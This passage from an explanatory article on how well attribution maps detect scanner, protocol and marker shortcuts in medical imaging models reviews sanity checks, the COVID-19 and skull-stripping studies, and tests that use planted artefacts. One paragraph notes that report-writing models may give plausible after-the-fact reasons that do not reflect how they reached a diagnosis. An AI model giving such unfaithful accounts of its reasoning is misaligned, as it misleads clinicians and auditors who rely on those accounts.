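| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this patch? | A fill for the patch | One patch | Localised artefacts with no duplicate elsewhere |
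| SHAP | What does this region add, on average over many combinations? | One or more images | One region, or one pixel with GradientSHAP | Localised artefacts, including repeated ones; diffuse ones if the reference lacks them |

### A brightness offset on a 10,000-pixel image

The faintness of diffuse artefacts is a matter of arithmetic. Take an image of 100 × 100 pixels and a linear model that adds up their brightness:

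f(x) = 0.002 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₀) + b.

The constant b is set so that a normal film scores 0. A lesion that makes 100 pixels brighter by 5 units each adds 100 × 5 × 0.002 = 1.0 to the score, or 0.01 per pixel. A new scanner adds an offset of 0.1 units to all 10,000 pixels, which raises the score by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 2.0, or 0.0002 per pixel when measured against the same image without the offset. The lesion's attribution per pixel is 50 times larger, although the offset adds twice as much to the score.

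If the alarm threshold is 1.5, the model flags every healthy patient on the new scanner (score 2.0) and misses patients with the lesion at the old hospital (score 1.0).

For a patient who has the lesion and was scanned on the new machine, integrated gradients assigns 0.0102 to each lesion pixel and 0.0002 to every other pixel. The baseline is the same film without the lesion or offset. Software usually rescales a map so that its largest value has the brightest colour. On a scale from 0 to 255, the lesion would be at 255 and the rest of the image at 5, which looks black. Anyone looking at this map would conclude that the model had found the lesion.

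The lesion pixels' scores add up to 1.02 and the other pixels' scores to 1.98, so 66% of the attribution lies outside the lesion. The picture hides this, but an auditor who calculates the attribution share would notice it. A healthy patient's map would also look odd, because every pixel would have the same score and the software would colour the whole image evenly.

With other choices, even the numbers are little help:

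- With a black baseline and a typical brightness of 50 units, an ordinary pixel gets 0.1 without the offset and 0.1002 with it. The map is just a copy of the film.
- The input gradient is 0.002 at every pixel of every film, on either scanner.
- Occlusion gives 1.0 for the lesion and about zero elsewhere if the software fills each patch with the brightness of its surroundings, because the fill contains the offset too.

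SHAP would correctly attribute 1.0 to the lesion and 2.0 to the offset if the auditor used those two as the features instead of pixels or regions. But the auditor would already have to suspect the offset and know how to remove it.

Real networks aren't linear, and many pipelines normalise brightness before the image reaches the model, which could remove such a simple offset. The same arithmetic applies to noise, blur or any other effect that spreads its contribution over thousands of pixels.

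### Vision transformers and report-writing models

Newer imaging models are often vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image more easily than convolutional networks can (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between the tokens.

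Input gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP work on a transformer as before, since they need only the model's output or its gradients. Grad-CAM needs some adjustment because a standard transformer has no final convolutional layer. Software usually arranges the tokens from a late layer in a grid. By that stage, a token from the middle of the lung may also hold information about a marker in the corner, so a highlight over the lung is weaker evidence that the lung mattered. Attention weights can't replace an attribution because they describe how the tokens mix, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the score.

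Some models write a report instead of producing a score, and can give reasons for a diagnosis in plain English, but those reasons are not an attribution. Such a model generates the explanation the same way it generates the diagnosis, piece by piece, based on the image and the text so far. No property like completeness, which ties integrated gradients to the score, guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the diagnosis. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that such text may be a plausible account constructed afterwards.

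A model's written explanation is even less reliable when the model uses a shortcut. Radiologists cite opacities in the lung, not the portable X-ray machine, as reasons for diagnosing pneumonia. A model trained on their reports could rely on the machine but would probably still write about an opacity. An auditor can get a real attribution from such a model by using its score for the word "pneumonia" as f(x). Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to image captions in a similar way.

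### Testing whether a map depends on the model

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes between a map's plausibility and its faithfulness. A plausible map highlights what a radiologist would expect, and a faithful map reflects the model's computation. Anyone can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but checking faithfulness requires a test.

In the best-known test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so if its map looks like the original, the original can't have shown much about what the trained network learned.

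Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed this test because its maps showed no change however many layers the researchers randomised. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, although on one measure, structural similarity, the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did.

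With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible after several more steps. The outline remained because the method multiplies the average gradients by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this difference is the image itself, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks much like the original.

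Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the digits and clothes in the test pictures. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

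Text, side markers, tubes and collimation borders have sharp edges in a radiograph. An attribution method that behaves like an edge detector will highlight them on almost any film, even when the model doesn't use them, which gives the auditor a false alarm. The same method won't highlight a smooth change in brightness, because it has no edges.

A method can pass the test on one dataset and fail it on another. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. Five failed on a pneumothorax dataset and two on a pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did guided backpropagation. This may be partly because of the pass mark. A method passed if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's film did.

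The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary and guided backpropagation both passed. An auditor should therefore run the test on the model and films being audited instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed.

Researchers still use the test on new models, sometimes with too much confidence in the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer called HiT and found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. This shows that the maps depend on the model's parameters, but such maps can still highlight the wrong pixels. The paper therefore goes too far in taking the result as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses.

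### Repeating the map after retraining

Arun and colleagues also checked whether maps stay the same when the model is retrained. They trained the same kind of network twice from different starting points and compared the two maps for each film, using a similarity index on which 1 means identical. They then compared maps from two different kinds of network. As a reference, they trained pairs of networks to directly outline the disease or draw a box around it.

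| Comparison | Dataset | Most similar maps | Least similar maps | Networks trained to locate the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of network, trained twice | Pneumothorax | XRAI, 0.643 | SmoothGrad, 0.176 | 0.976 |
| Same kind of network, trained twice | Pneumonia | XRAI, 0.836 | SmoothGrad, 0.270 | 0.802 |
| Two kinds of network | Pneumothorax | XRAI, 0.487 | Input gradients, 0.169 | – |
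| Two kinds of network | Pneumonia | XRAI, 0.754 | SmoothGrad, 0.184 | – |

XRAI, which pools integrated gradients over whole regions, failed the randomisation test on both datasets, although it looks the most dependable of the eight methods. Part of its consistency may come from the image, since its regions don't depend on what the network has learned.

Low similarity is also hard to interpret, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features, and their maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires explanations to agree across models. SmoothGrad and SHAP use random samples, which can also make maps differ. An auditor can at least check for this cause by running the method twice on the same model and film, since any difference between those two maps must come from the method.

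### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The largest of these comparisons is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; final version published October 2022). They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on ensembles of 30 networks trained on CheXpert. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on the test X-rays as the reference. Three others outlined the same findings independently to give a human benchmark.

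*Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley's trade-press article on the published study, reports that Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference, but its overlap was 24% worse on average than that of the second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and was larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the second group did.

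Of the ten findings, "support devices" is the most relevant to an auditor, because models can use these tubes and wires as shortcuts. The model recognised them very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only 35.7% of the films where the model had correctly detected one. A model could therefore plausibly depend on a chest drain while its map peaks somewhere else.

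Earlier, Arun and colleagues compared their eight methods with a much less demanding baseline. They averaged the outlines of every pneumothorax in the training and tuning films and used the result as the map for every patient. On a scale where 1 means highlighting all the diseased pixels and nothing else, this average map scored 0.142. XRAI, at 0.224, was the only method that did significantly better, and four did significantly worse. A network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404.

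Later studies have not removed the doubt. In 2024, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested maps on brain MRI and chest X-rays by measuring how well they picked out the information the model needed. On one of its two measures, random masks sometimes beat established methods. The same year, *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared maps with human annotations on CT scans of people who might have drowned. The median overlap was 0.48 for one network, 0.34 for another and 0.14 for a third. The third network's maps were so coarse that they covered the whole annotated area and much more, so its low score is weak evidence of what the network used.

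*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports a mammography study in which the brightest point fell inside the lesion in only 41% of Grad-CAM maps. Two related methods did worse, at 30% and 35%.

None of these comparisons measures faithfulness directly. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful map should miss the disease and would therefore score poorly. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether the model or the saliency method is responsible for poor localisation. Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2017, which is why they designed a method from mathematical requirements instead of test results.

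### When a map highlights something outside the lung

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises treating a highlight on the wrong part of the image as an immediate red flag. As a reason to investigate, that is sensible, but the model may be innocent. Suppose a pneumonia map is brightest over the side marker. The method could produce that highlight in several ways, even if the marker has almost no effect on the diagnosis:

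- The method responds to edges, and the marker has the sharpest edges on the film.
- The baseline is black and the marker is very bright, so a tiny gradient becomes a large attribution.
- The highlight is a coarse Grad-CAM cell that draws on nearby anatomy.
- The covering patch in an occlusion test looks strange to the network.
- Every attribution on the film is small, and the software has rescaled the map so that the largest one looks bright.

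Most of these are easy to check. The auditor can randomise the network's weights and see whether the marker stays bright, repeat integrated gradients with a baseline that includes the marker, and look at the map's values before rescaling. Trying a method from a different family also helps, as long as the auditor doesn't just keep whichever map looks more sensible. If the marker still stands out, the next step is to remove it from the image and see whether the model's score changes.

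Few published studies have tested their explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included explanations, but only one formally measured their quality. Advice has since become stricter. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer*, a review from December 2025, recommends measuring how an explanation responds to altered inputs, how consistent it is between runs, and whether it helps clinicians make better decisions.

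## Inspecting maps for signs of scanner and protocol effects

Despite these weaknesses, researchers have used attribution maps to find real faults in imaging models. The most convincing published cases involve lung CT, chest X-rays and brain MRI, and in all of them the researchers also had other evidence.

### The scanner table in lung fibrosis CT

Choi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a single three-dimensional CT scan whether a patient's idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis would progress or remain stable. The scans came from a hospital where staff often scanned the sickest patients on their backs instead of face down. The researchers reoriented the scans so that the anatomy always faced the same way, which removed the most obvious sign of position. But the scanner table was still visible, behind the back of patients who had lain face up and in front of the chest of those who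 had lain face down.

In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, sensitivity and specificity were both about 100%. On an independent test set, sensitivity fell to 45.3% and specificity to 54.7%, and the model misclassified every patient scanned face up. The model's predictions were useless because it flagged the same share of patients, 45.3%, in the group whose disease progressed and the group that stayed stable.

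In the model with the bias, two kinds of map highlighted the scanner table. One came from trainable attention, a layer inside the network that learns to multiply each part of the image by a weight between 0 and 1. This map also highlighted the edges of the lung and body. The other was a Grad-CAM map, computed after training. In a model without the bias, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the inside of the lung.

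The errors on face-up patients are good evidence that position affected the predictions, and the maps suggest how the model could detect it. But position probably wasn't the only problem. If the model had predicted progression for every face-up patient and no one else, it could have been wrong about all the face-up patients only if all of them were stable. It would then have caught none of the patients who progressed, but it caught 45.3%. The article doesn't report how many patients were in the test or how many maps showed the table, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure the table explains.

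### When there is no outside hospital to test on

Choi and colleagues use this case to argue that explanations can help when a team has no external data. A held-out test set has the same bias as the training data, but a map can highlight the table without any outside images. Someone who knows that the table is unrelated to lung scarring can then see the problem before the team releases the model. In a related pair of models, the one that attended to areas outside the lungs scored better on held-out patients, so a team choosing by score alone would have picked the more suspect model.

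In the fibrosis case, however, an independent test exposed the fault much more clearly than the maps did. It showed that the model had become useless, which no map could have shown. The maps therefore agreed with a failure that the researchers could measure in another way, but the case doesn't show how often maps would catch such a failure when nobody can measure it.

The researchers recommend first checking how acquisition conditions relate to the labels. This easier check would also have exposed the link with position, before anyone trained a model.

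Some acquisition effects are easier to find without maps. Choi and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, tested on CT scans from five multicentre trials. Software had reconstructed each patient's raw scanner data in several ways, so the researchers could compare versions of the same scan. They trained the model on one set of reconstruction conditions and tested it on two others. Performance dropped in those tests, although cross-validation had not revealed a problem. A statistical analysis linked the drop to slice thickness and a measure of X-ray exposure. Both produce diffuse differences, which maps tend to show poorly.

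### Side markers and shoulders in COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on positive films from one source and negative films from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicted the label almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks had learned.

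The study used two datasets. The first followed the usual approach, combining positive films from an online collection of 408 radiographs, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with negative films from the NIH. The second was meant to be fairer. Its positive and negative films came from the same region of Spain and were published by the same research team, though the positive films came from several hospitals and the negative ones from only one.

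A network trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out films from that dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost roughly half or a little more of their advantage over guessing. The fairer dataset didn't prevent the problem, and it still contained large differences in technique between positive and negative films. The X-ray beam entered from the front in 58.1% of the positive films but only 4.7% of the negative ones.

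The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on X-rays from outside sources. Performance also didn't improve when the researchers counted an X-ray from Spain as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which made the labels more like those in the first dataset.

The maps were made with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, in this case COVID-negative training films. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted side markers, which differed in style between the sources. Some highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared only in the online collection. Others highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. In the map for one positive film, the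 bottom corners were brightest.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the markers affected the model's predictions. They took one positive and one negative film, swapped their side markers, and recorded the change in the model's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size to see how much any such edit would change the model's output.

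| Change to the film | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film given the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive film given the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative film with the shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

One small marker raised the model's predicted probability for the negative film from almost zero to about 50%. The reported p-value implies that only four of the 1,000 random patches raised it more. The positive film still scored clearly positive after its marker was removed, so the model must also have been using something else in that film.

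The maps led to the shoulder test because they highlighted the shoulders only in the positive films, where the shoulders tended to sit at the upper border, slightly higher than in the negative films. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative film into the top corners, the film's score rose and the map began to highlight them. The model still classified the film as negative, but the score changed more than it did with nearly all random patches.

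A third source of evidence was a pair of image-generating networks trained to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The networks changed the density of the lungs, which is a plausible sign of disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders. These changes alone show only how the two groups of films differ, so the researchers ran the altered films through their classifiers. They found that the predictions reliably changed to match the films' new appearance.

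A simpler check is to average all the films in each collection, which needs no model and can be done before training. When the researchers did this, the averages showed the differences in markers and borders. This works because markers tend to appear in the same place.

DeGrave and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than Choi and colleagues. They consider explanations a prerequisite for clinical use even when external data are available, because a shortcut may also work at the outside hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in films from both datasets, and patient position differed between positive and negative films in both. Some of the remaining external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 could therefore come from shared shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. That is plausible,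 but they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

Without follow-up tests, highlighted markers only suggest that a network relies on them. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) examined maps for films from Leeds that a network had correctly identified as positive. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted relevant areas, often in the lower lungs. Finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. The paper says only that these highlights may reflect shortcuts, which seems right because gradient maps can respond to sharp edges. The comparison also shows why an auditor looking for small artefacts shouldn't rely on Grad-CAM alone.

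### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's MRI

Differences between hospitals can also come from the software that prepares images for a model. Many brain MRI pipelines use skull-stripping, which deletes everything outside the brain and leaves the brain on a black background. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) asked whether the sharp edge that skull-stripping creates around the brain affects what a network learns.

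Researchers took 990 MRI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, matched by age and sex. All the scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research collection, and from machines with the same field strength and similar settings. The researchers prepared every scan with and without the skull. They also made three black-and-white versions of each, turning every point brighter than a threshold white and every other point black. This removes the subtle contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the brain's shape.

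For each of the eight kinds of image, they trained the same small network up to 30 times, with ten different splits of the data and three random starting points. All scans from one person stayed on the same side of each split. These were the average AUCs:

| Image | Skull kept | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.80 |
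| Black and white, highest threshold | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Tinauer and colleagues found that removing the skull raised the greyscale AUC from 0.71 to 0.82. Removing the grey-white contrast as well made little further difference. Fewer than 10% of their comparisons between the skull-stripped greyscale and black-and-white networks showed a significant difference.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the network's output score and passes it back through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. In the version used here, only positive contributions count:

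Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer, aᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer before, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight between them, with negative weights set to zero. Repeating the step down to the image gives a score for every point in the brain.

In networks trained on skull-stripped images, the highest scores lay mainly along the edge of the brain. Removing the grey-white contrast changed the maps relatively little. The resulting maps had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from the network trained on greyscale skull-stripped images, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for maps from networks trained on images with the skull.

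The AUCs are better evidence than the maps. The edge of a stripped brain is one of the sharpest in the image, so a method that tends to follow edges would highlight it whatever the network had learned. All the skull-stripped versions share this outline, which could also make their maps similar. This version of LRP discards negative values much as guided backpropagation does, so its maps need the randomisation test too. The AUCs avoid this problem, but they show only that shape is enough to reach 0.82, and the greyscale network may still have used some contrast.

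Whether the brain's outline counts as a shortcut is also debatable, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and the outline therefore carries real information about the disease. Tinauer and colleagues call brain volume a well-established feature, but they worry that image preparation pushes the network towards volume and away from subtler changes in the tissue. This may happen even without skull-stripping. When the skull was left in place and the images were converted to black and white at the highest threshold, the AUC was 0.78, and the maps included the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

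The study gives auditors good reason to test a model on scans prepared in several ways, because another hospital may use different skull-stripping software or none.

### From a few striking maps to all of them

Published cases like these are a selected sample. A team can report a fault when its maps highlight the scanner table, but if the model uses the table and the maps look normal, the team doesn't know there is anything to report. If maps revealed the fault in only 20 of 100 flawed models, the literature could still consist of 20 successes. These cases therefore show that maps can help find a real fault, but provide almost no evidence about how often maps miss one.

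A second kind of selection occurs within each study, because a few printed maps represent hundreds. An auditor can avoid this by computing maps for a large set of images and measuring them all.

### Measuring where the attribution falls

The simplest measure is the attribution share, the fraction of a map's total absolute attribution that falls in a chosen region R:

share(R) = Σ |φᵢ| over pixels in R / Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels.

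Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out. The region might be everything outside the body, the scanner table or a box around a side marker. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of measure to check whether their maps locate artefacts such as a timestamp.

A region's share of the attribution means little until the auditor compares it with the region's share of the film's area. If 40% of a film's pixels lie outside the body, a uniform map puts 0.40 of its attribution there, so a share of 0.40 is no sign of a shortcut. A share of 0.60 would be 1.5 times the uniform value. For a side marker covering 0.5% of the film, even a share of 0.10 would be 20 times the uniform value and worth investigating.

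The uniform value isn't always the right comparison. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, for instance, the share outside the body may be low even if the model uses the black border. The comparison can also miss diffuse artefacts. In the earlier example of a brightness offset, 66% of the attribution lay outside the lesion, but that area made up 99% of the image, so the share was below the uniform value and would have passed.

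Comparing films from different scanners works better in that example. With the same kind of baseline, none of the attribution falls outside the lesion in a film from the old scanner, but 66% does in a film of the lesion from the new scanner. The auditor should compare films within one diagnosis, because different diseases occupy different parts of the image. Pooling diagnoses can hide a change, as it did for Chapagai and colleagues.

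Averages can hide a shortcut that affects few patients. If 5% of films contain a marker, and its usual location receives 0.30 of the attribution in those films but 0.01 in the others, the average share is only about 0.025. Sorting the films by this share and looking at those at the top would reveal the marker immediately.

The share also doesn't depend on how much of the artefact a map covers. Pahde and colleagues added a dark circle to skin images, imitating the view through a microscope. Their maps overlapped poorly with the whole artefact because the models mainly used the circle's border. A measure of overlap would have penalised those maps, but the poor overlap doesn't matter to an auditor because a model that uses only the border is still using the artefact.

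### Clustering maps with SpRAy

An auditor must choose a region in advance to calculate an attribution share, but spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) looks for unusual groups of maps without a preselected region. Pahde and colleagues describe the method as grouping maps by similarity, so that an auditor can inspect each group instead of every map. In an early success, it was used to discover that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

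The auditor first computes a map for each image with the same predicted disease. Mixing diseases would mostly produce one group per disease. The next step is to measure the distance between every pair of maps, for example with the cosine distance

d(r, s) = 1 − (r · s) / (‖r‖ ‖s‖),

where r and s are two maps written as long lists of numbers. Two maps with the same pattern have a distance of 0, and two non-negative maps with no highlighted pixels in common have a distance of 1. Spectral clustering then treats the maps as points in a network, with strong links between similar maps, and looks for groups with many strong links inside and few to the rest. A small, separate group may contain images in which the model used a different clue.

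Someone with medical knowledge has to look at the images in a group to decide what the group means. Some patients have an unusual form of a disease, and a model may correctly use an unusual clue for them.

The distance formula also explains SpRAy's main limit. Suppose one map puts all its attribution on a marker in the left corner and another puts it all on the same marker in the right corner. The maps share no highlighted pixels, so their distance is 1, the same as the distance from either one to a map that highlights only the lung, even though both films show the same shortcut. SpRAy on ordinary maps therefore works best for artefacts that keep roughly the same position, such as a scanner table or a hospital's standard text.

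Pahde and colleagues clustered the maps from a melanoma classifier. This separated out the images with the dark microscope circle, which always surrounded the lesion. But images with rulers, which appear in different places and at different angles, were scattered across the whole plot.

### Clustering internal relevance scores

One solution is to cluster scores from inside the network. Methods such as LRP assign relevance to every internal unit on the way back to the image. In a convolutional network, these units form channels, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs. For each channel c, the auditor keeps only the highest relevance at any position:

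r_c = max over positions (h, w) of R_c,h,w.

This describes which patterns the network used but not where they were. Suppose one channel responds to side markers and another to lung opacities. A film with the marker on the left and one with the marker on the right might both score (0.9, 0.1), while a film with an opacity scores (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the two marker films is now 0, and each is about 0.78 from the opacity film.

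In the melanoma classifier, Pahde and colleagues clustered the relevance of channels about three-quarters of the way through the network. This separated the ruler images as well as those with the microscope circle. Unlike in the invented example, several real channels may respond to the same pattern, and one may respond to several unrelated patterns, so a group can be hard to interpret.

The researchers also used the same scores to compare channels instead of images. They grouped channels that contributed to the same predictions, then looked for channels unlike the rest. One unusual group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. A tint has no fixed position, so this approach may help with some diffuse artefacts that are hard to see in ordinary maps.

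They also tested a diffuse artefact in radiology by brightening chest X-rays from CheXpert that showed an enlarged heart. The comparison of channels didn't reveal it clearly, but SpRAy did, as did a related method that summarises each group by its typical pattern of internal relevance. This is encouraging, though the researchers had added the brightness themselves and knew what to look for. An auditor who finds a group of films with no obvious object in common may struggle to recognise that they share the same change in brightness.

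Looking for outliers can also miss a shortcut that the model uses for most patients with a disease, because those patients form the main group. Pahde and colleagues found that strong artificial shortcuts, including a timestamp added to images of the gut, could be hard to spot as outliers. In radiology, this could easily happen when most positive films come from one machine. The auditor therefore has to inspect the largest groups as well as the outliers.

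Once a group looks suspicious, a few of its images can help find others. The researchers trained a linear probe to separate images with and without a known artefact. This gives a direction h in the network's feature space, and each new image x gets a score

s(x) = h · a(x),

where a(x) is its list of features. Sorting by this score puts the images most likely to contain the artefact first. On CheXpert, where films showing an enlarged heart contain pacemakers more often than films from healthy patients do, the highest-scoring films without a pacemaker label included some with visible pacemakers. An auditor can correct those labels and count again how strongly the artefact is associated with the disease.

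## Testing explanations on artefacts planted on purpose

To find out how often maps miss a shortcut, researchers need models with known faults. They can make these by planting an artefact in the training images of one class, so that the model learns to rely on it. The explanation method has missed the fault if the maps of these models look normal, and it raises false alarms if the maps of clean models also highlight the artefact.

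### How to build a model with a known fault

Adebayo and colleagues set out the design in their 2022 paper on unknown spurious correlations. One of their tasks was to sort children's hand radiographs into five age groups by the maturity of the bones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an artefact and one class. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the films of children who had not yet reached puberty.
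2. Train one model on the altered films and another on the original films.
3. Check that only the model trained on the altered films relies on the tag.
4. Compute maps from both models, for films with the tag and for the same films without it.
5. Measure how similar the maps are to each other and to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

The check in step 3 uses what the researchers call the spurious score. For an artefact tied to class j, it is

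score = P(the model predicts j with the artefact | it predicts another class without it).

Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged films to the other four age groups. The researchers add the tag to all of them, and the model now puts 900 in the pre-puberty group, so its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for at least one artefact, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

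These faults are more extreme than many real ones. In an earlier study cited by Pedersen and colleagues, a network trained on NIH films detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 on films with a chest drain and 0.770 on films without one. The network relied on the drain but still performed better than chance without it. A planted tag that overrides the anatomy in more than 85% of films should be easier to find.

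### Tags, stripes and blur on hands and knees

Adebayo and colleagues used 12,282 hand radiographs for training, 5,778 knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and a set of dog photographs. Besides the tag, they planted a pair of vertical stripes and a blur confined to the background. They trained a small network and a larger standard network, ResNet-50, five times each from different random starting points. The attribution methods were input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation.

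They compared maps with the structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical, and defined three measures:

- **Known artefact.** Take the faulty model's map of a film with the artefact and compare it with the ideal map. A high value is good.
- **Unknown artefact.** Compare the faulty and clean models' maps of a film without the artefact. This imitates an auditor who has never heard of the tag and happens to look at ordinary films. A high value is bad, because the faulty model then looks just like a clean one.
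- **False alarm.** Compare the two models' maps of a film with the artefact. A variant compares the clean model's map with the ideal map. High values are bad here too, because the clean model's map then suggests a fault it doesn't have.

These are the results for the tag on hand radiographs, with one row for the blur:

| Comparison | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
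|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tag: faulty model against ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: clean model against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm: clean model against faulty model | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unknown tag: clean model against faulty model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Known blur: faulty model against ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

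All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it (top row), but they also highlighted it when the model ignored it, and the match with the ideal map was then only 0.09 to 0.21 lower. On knee radiographs, the gap for SmoothGrad was 0.01. On dog photographs, the input gradients of clean models matched the ideal map slightly better than those of faulty models did (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted on one of these maps would therefore have learned very little about the model.

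Guided backpropagation performed best on known tags but worst on false alarms, as one would expect from a method that behaves like an edge detector.

The researchers also tried two kinds of explanation that don't produce maps. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, which the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the maps. However, the user has to think of testing for a tag. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and clean models. The other kind ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Tagged films rose in the ranking for the faulty models, but an auditor would have to start from a tagged film and notice what the top-ranked films had in common.

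Software could in principle propose the concepts by cutting images into segments. In a side experiment, segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded from these results and a user study that explanations can help an auditor confirm that a model relies on a visible artefact they already suspect. They advise computing the map on images that contain the artefact, for the class it is tied to. Given their own false-alarm figures, even this limited advice seems optimistic for maps.

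### Why blur defeated the maps

The models certainly used the blur, because they had passed the same check as the models that used the tag. Yet on hand radiographs the match with the ideal map fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. Adebayo and colleagues describe blur as a non-visible artefact and don't analyse the failure in detail, but it has several likely causes.

Each pixel receives little attribution for blur, as with the brightness offset on the 10,000-pixel image. Blur also removes the edges that many maps tend to follow. With integrated gradients, the black baseline further reduces attribution in the background of a hand radiograph, which is mostly dark.

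The ideal map may also be part of the problem. It covers the whole background, but a network could recognise the blur from one corner, or from the border where the sharp hand meets the blurred background. A faithful map of such a network would highlight only that part and score badly.

The exact figures are also uncertain, because an appendix table in the same paper lists similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same blur comparison on hand radiographs. Adebayo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their main text is consistent with the lower figures, as is other work they cite, in which maps missed artefacts that people can't easily see.

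### Is image similarity a sound yardstick?

The structural similarity index was designed for comparing pictures. In each small window of maps a and b, it computes

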